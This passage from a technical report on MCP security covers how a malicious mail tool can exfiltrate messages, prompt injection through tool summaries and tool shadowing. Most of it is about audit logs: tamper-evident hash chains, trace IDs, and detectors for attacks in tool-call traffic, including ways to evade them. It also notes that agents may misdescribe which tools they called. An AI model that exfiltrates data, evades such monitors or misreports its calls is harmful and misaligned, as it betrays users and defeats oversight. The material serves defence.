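| Send mail as the user | Succeeds | Refused | Refused |
| Upload messages to the attacker's website | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Save messages in the attacker's own account at the same mail service | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Get the model to pass messages to another server | May succeed | May succeed | May succeed |

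The read-only token prevents changes to the account but doesn't keep the mail private. Exposing the mail could still be serious, because a mailbox often contains links for resetting other passwords. The network rule blocks the simplest way to send the mail out.

The fifth row shows a gap in the network rule, which checks a request's destination but not which account it uses. The attacker can put a token for their own mailbox in the hidden code and save the stolen messages there as drafts. The user could close this gap with a small program outside the container that adds the user's token to each request and removes any other. The tool would then never hold the user's token, so it couldn't leak it.

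The last row is a prompt injection through the tool's summary. Neither the token nor the network rule stops it, because the other server makes the outgoing request with its own permissions.

These limits make the assistant less useful. With a read-only token it can suggest a reply, but the user has to copy and send it. A tool whose purpose is to send mail, such as `postmark-mcp`, can't work with a read-only token.

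If the mail tool were a remote server, the network rule wouldn't help, because the messages would already be on the operator's computer. The user would have to limit what the token can read, for instance to a single mail folder, if the mail service allows that.

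## What can an audit log of tool calls prove?

A mail tool with a read-only token can still copy a whole mailbox, and the user may not discover the theft until much later. An audit log records who called which tool, when, and with what data, which can help the user work out what happened. If the log is complete and unaltered, it shows what the logging program sent and received, but not what a server did with the data.

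The Model Context Protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that clients log tool use for auditing. Shen and colleagues count the lack of a built-in audit trail as a threat in its own right, because an attacker who works through an agent may leave nothing for investigators to recover.

### What a useful record contains

Take the call in which Acme's assistant posts a database password as a comment on issue 42. In an invented format, a good record of it could look like this:

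```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-06T09:02:11Z",
  "user": "dana@acme.example",
  "agent": "code-assistant 4.1",
  "server": "https://issues.example.com/mcp",
  "reportedServerVersion": "2.3.0",
  "definitionHash": "[PLACEHOLDER: SHA-256 hash]",
  "tool": "add_comment",
  "arguments": { "repo": "acme/webshop", "number": 42,
                 "body": "[PLACEHOLDER: bug summary and password]" },
  "result": "comment 118 created",
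  "approval": "always allow, chosen on 2026-10-01",
  "policy": "permitted by the rule for repo"
}
```

| Field | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Time | Put the calls in order and compare them with other systems' logs |
| User and agent | Find whose permissions the call used and who else runs the same software |
| Server and version | Find other users of a server that turns out to be harmful |
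| Hash of the definition | Check whether the model read the approved text |
| Arguments | See what data left and where it went |
| Result | Find hostile text that the model read before its next call |
| Approval | Tell a decision about this call from an old "always allow" |
| Policy decision | Find the rule that needs to change |

This record shows that a password leaked, but not why. The explanation is in the earlier record of `fetch_issue`, whose result contains the attacker's text. The investigator also needs to know which file the model read in between. A host may have its own function for reading files, so a log limited to MCP calls could miss that step. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also recommends recording the prompt that led to each call.

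To reveal tool shadowing, the record of each call must also include the hashes of all the tool definitions in the model's context, and the host must keep one copy of each definition. In Invariant Labs' email demonstration, the model never called the malicious addition tool, so without those hashes, a record of the email call would contain only the hash of the legitimate email tool's definition.

Some guidance recommends logging much less. The sample record in the MCP Server Security Standard's *Comprehensive Audit Logging* has the time, the user, the tool's name, part of a hash of the arguments, the word "success" and a network address. If the tool is `read_file`, an investigator can see that somebody read a file but not which one. They could hash the arguments for a file they suspect and compare the result with the logged hash, but that only works if they guess the arguments exactly.

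### Logs in three places

The host, a gateway and the server can each keep a log, and each sees a different part of the exchange.

| Who keeps the log | What it can record | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's request, the text the model read, approvals, calls and results | What a server does between a call and its result, and calls from other hosts |
| Gateway | Remote calls from every host that uses it, and its own policy decisions | Local servers that use stdio, and usually the user's request and approval |
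| Server | The calls it receives, the caller's credentials, and its own requests to other services | The rest of the conversation, other servers' tools, and whether the user approved |

The host's log is usually the best place to start, because only the host sees both the conversation and the calls. But it is often stored on the user's computer, where a malicious local server with the user's permissions may be able to edit it. A gateway's log is on another machine, and the Coalition for Secure AI points out that a gateway also saves developers from building the same logging into every component.

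None of the three necessarily records what a local server does outside the protocol. A malicious weather server can read the user's SSH keys and upload them without sending any MCP messages, while the host's log shows one call with the argument "New York". The operating system can record which files a program opens and which addresses it contacts. A company that runs local servers needs those records too, although they don't show which user request, if any, the program was handling.

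With a remote server, some facts are recorded only in the operator's log. The Coalition for Secure AI cites a May 2025 incident at Asana, the project-management software company, in which a flaw in keeping customers' data separate may have exposed data across up to 1,000 companies. A customer's host could have recorded its own calls, but not whether another company received that customer's data.

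An investigator can also compare logs kept in different places. If the mail service's log contains a request that is missing from the host's log, someone may have stolen the token, or the MCP server may have used it without a tool call.

An agent's own account of what it did is a poor substitute for any of these. The testing tool in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) records the protocol's messages rather than relying on the agent's account, because agents can leave out, rename or misdescribe the tools they called.

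### Following one request through several programs

To compare logs, an investigator has to know which entries belong to the same request. Times help, but a busy server may handle hundreds of calls a second. The July 2026 specification documents a way to attach a shared identifier to a call, using the conventions of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does. The client puts the identifier in the call's metadata:

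```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long value is the trace ID, which stays the same throughout the request. The next value identifies the step that sent this message, and the final `01` means that the sender may have recorded the trace. For the weather lookup, the process could go like this:

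1. The user asks about the weather. The host creates a trace ID and records a first step, which OpenTelemetry calls a span.
2. The client records the call to `get_weather` as a second span and sends the server the trace ID with the ID of this span.
3. The server records a third span and notes the client's span as its parent. It sends the same trace ID to the outside weather service, along with the ID of its own span.
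4. Each program sends its spans to a system that collects them and arranges them in a tree.

```text
Trace 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c
└─ Answer the user's question        host
   └─ Call get_weather               client
      └─ Look up New York            weather server
         └─ Return the forecast      outside weather service
```

Of the two other reserved keys, `tracestate` carries data for particular monitoring products and `baggage` carries any labels the developer wants to pass along. Several software kits used these names before the specification included them. *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (Cole, 2025) explains that the link between the logs would have broken if one developer had written `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` instead of `traceparent`.

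Trace identifiers remain optional, and developers have to do some work to make them useful. According to Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for AI applications, clients and servers produce separate traces unless someone passes the identifier between them. The official Ruby SDK, described in Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, delivers the identifiers unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to their own tracing software.

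A company also gets the complete tree only if every program sends its spans to the same place. The operator of a third-party server will usually keep its spans to itself, and a malicious operator can leave some out. Many tracing systems also store only a sample of requests to save money. A sample is enough to find slow software, but it can miss a single malicious call, so an audit log has to record every call.

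### Why the protocol is dropping its own logging

The protocol's logging feature, which is not an audit log, lets a server send the client messages about its own work, such as "Connection failed", each with one of eight severity levels. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) forbids a server to send these messages while handling a request unless the client asked for them in that request. It also forbids including credentials and personal information, so the messages can't contain much of what an investigator needs.

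The July 2026 version deprecated the feature, so it still works but new software shouldn't use it. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) gives two reasons: developers already had better alternatives, and every client and server had to support extra message types that added little value. A local server can write to standard error, the usual output channel for diagnostic messages, and developers can use OpenTelemetry for structured records. According to Model Context Protocol, the maintainers could remove the feature in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027.

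Van Gent expects removal to have minimal security implications. That seems right, since a malicious server could always have sent false messages or none. But customers of honest remote servers will lose these messages unless they arrange access with the operator, because they can't read the server's standard error and OpenTelemetry records go wherever the operator sends them.

### A log with three linked entries

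Anyone who can edit an ordinary log can change an entry without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it. The program that keeps the log calculates a hash for each entry from the previous hash and the new entry:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and *H* is the hash function. A real log would use SHA-256. This example represents each entry with an invented number and uses the toy function *H*(*h*, *e*) = (3*h* + *e*)² mod 1009, which a reader can check with a calculator. The starting value *h*₀ is 0.

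1. The model fetches issue 42 (*e*₁ = 412). The hash is (3 × 0 + 412)² mod 1009 = 232.
2. The model reads the file with the database password (*e*₂ = 350). The hash is (3 × 232 + 350)² mod 1009 = 360.
3. The model posts a comment (*e*₃ = 718). The hash is (3 × 360 + 718)² mod 1009 = 977.

Suppose an attacker edits the second entry so that the model seems to have read a harmless file. The new entry has the number 521. An auditor who recalculates its hash gets (3 × 232 + 521)² mod 1009 = 886, but the log contains 360, which shows that somebody has changed the log.

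An attacker who controls the whole log can remove the mismatch by replacing 360 with 886 and recalculating the third hash, which becomes (3 × 886 + 718)² mod 1009 = 721. Every entry now matches its hash, and an auditor who has only this log can't tell that it is false.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash in the rebuilt log |
|---|---|---|
| Model fetches issue 42 | 232 | 232 |
| Model reads a file | 360 | 886 |
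| Model posts a comment | 977 | 721 |

An outside copy of the latest hash prevents this. If Acme had sent 977 to a separate system that the attacker couldn't reach, the auditor would compare it with 721 and know that the log had changed. One copied hash protects all the entries up to that point. The attacker has no practical way to construct a different history that ends in the same SHA-256 hash, although it would be easy with the toy function.

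The attacker can still change any entries added since the last outside copy. If Acme copies the hash once an hour, up to an hour of calls is unprotected. A mismatch doesn't restore the original entries, so Acme also needs a backup of the log.

Signed receipts, such as those from the *Epistemic Guard* proxy, offer similar protection for single calls. If the user keeps them, the proxy's operator can't quietly delete a call from its log, because the user can produce a receipt with the operator's signature. But the private key has to be somewhere an attacker can't use it. An attacker who controls the signing program can have it sign a false receipt. A missing receipt also doesn't prove that no call took place.

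### Accurate logs of false claims

The hashes show whether anyone has changed an entry, but not whether the entry was true when the program wrote it. For example, the current specification lets each server report its own version, which the protocol doesn't verify. A malicious server can report the version that Acme approved, and an intact log will then contain the wrong version. For a local server, the host can record the hash of the installed package instead.

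The name of the user can also be misleading. If all employees share one API key, the log may show only that somebody at the company made the call. Token passthrough can cause the log to identify the wrong program. The Coalition for Secure AI lists corrupted audit trails among the consequences of weak authentication.

The `postmark-mcp` case shows that an accurate log can still mislead. An investigator who had only the host's log would conclude that each email went only to the right person. Postmark's mail service, which delivered the blind copies, was better placed to record them.

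The host's log could still have helped once Koi identified the malicious version. If it recorded the installed version and each call, a company could have listed the messages the attacker probably received, leaving out those built from templates. A company whose log didn't record the version would have had to assume every email sent since installation was stolen.

Logs were more useful in Glow Labs' study of outdated MCP servers, where complete session records showed that one agent had ignored a deprecation notice. A log of only the installation command wouldn't have shown that the agent had seen the notice. Even a complete log of tool calls would have been little use to a ClawHub user who pasted the attacker's script into a terminal, because the download wasn't a tool call.

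### Can software find the attack in a log?

A large company logs too many tool calls for people to read them all, so researchers have tried to detect attacks automatically. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on 605 normal agent sessions and 3,797 sessions in which an attacker had altered tool inputs, outputs or both. Some detectors used only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, while others used the text of the arguments and results.

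The study measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares one detector's AUROC on tasks it hadn't seen in training with its AUROC when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing.

| Information used | New tasks | Tasks also in training |
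|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Arguments and results | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The detector without access to the text was barely useful on new tasks. Its results in the last column look much better because it could learn which tools go with which task, without learning to recognise an attack. A simpler method that used the text reached 0.975 on new tasks.

Even these figures may overstate how well the detector would work in real use. The normal sessions came from eight models, but all the attacks in this dataset targeted a single one, so a detector could have done well partly by recognising that model's style. About 86% of the sessions contained an attack, whereas almost none would in an ordinary company. The detector runs only after a session has finished, so it can help an investigator but can't stop the theft.

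AUROC doesn't give the number of false alarms, which depends on how suspicious a session must look before the detector flags it. Zavrak cites an earlier detector that used OpenTelemetry traces and wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless traces. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless sessions a day would have 667 false alarms to review. Another detector caught up to 98% of the silent failures it looked for in such traces, but these studies didn't test MCP specifically.

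*TraceAegis* (2025) tested detection on two agents connected to MCP servers, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. According to Zavrak, it achieved an F1 score above 0.94. F1 combines recall (the detection rate) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), and a score above 0.94 means both were above 88%. That is a good result, but the detector first needs labelled examples of how each agent normally works. The two agents had fairly fixed procedures, and a general-purpose assistant's normal behaviour would be harder to describe with such examples.

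Some attacks consist of calls that each look harmless. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, cite a test in which such sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.1. They propose a proxy that examines the last ten calls together and blocks the next one if, for example, the agent has just read sensitive data and is about to send it out. They haven't tested the design because they found no suitable collection of labelled sessions. Instead, they worked through five known attacks on paper. The rule for outgoing data covers only a few calls after the sensitive read, so an attacker who knew this could evade it by making harmless calls in between. A legitimate request to email a confidential report might also trigger the rule.

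*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes software that makes a plan from the user's task and the list of available tools, then checks each call against the plan. It sends only the calls that don't fit to a slower reasoning model. This should take less computation than asking a model about every call, but a poisoned tool definition already in the list might influence the plan.

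### The privacy cost and the law

Recording the arguments and results of tool calls makes a log useful, but it also exposes sensitive data to anyone who can read the log. Acme's log would contain the stolen database password, and an assistant connected to a mailbox would copy private emails into the log during ordinary work. But Zavrak's results suggest that attacks would be much harder to detect if a company kept only metadata.

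Hashing the arguments doesn't always protect them. Telephone numbers, for example, are few enough that someone could hash every possible one and find the match. Adding a secret key or a long random value to the calculation prevents this, provided the company stores it separately from the log. A company can also remove known passwords before writing an entry, encrypt the rest, and let investigators read it only after an alarm.

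Trace data can also disclose information to outsiders. A third-party server can use the trace ID to see which calls belong to the same request. A careless developer could also put a customer's name in `baggage`, which the client sends to the server. The proposal for these fields advises developers to follow their usual data-handling rules.

The law can require a company both to keep logs and to limit them. Once the European Union AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 12 will require those systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 will require the companies that provide or use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, set a different rule. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and assessing people's credit, so an ordinary coding assistant would generally not be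 covered. Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it has no general list of fields to record, such as tool arguments or definitions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data in any of these logs. Article 5 limits the data to what is necessary for its purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form longer than that purpose requires. The article sets no fixed retention period, so a company has to choose one and be able to justify it.

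Deleting old entries interferes with checking a tamper-evident log, because each hash depends on the earlier entries. The company can avoid this by storing the arguments and results separately and logging only a hash of them, calculated with a random value. When the retention period ends, it deletes the arguments, results and random value but keeps the hash. An auditor can still check that nobody has altered the sequence of calls, but can no longer see what the calls contained.
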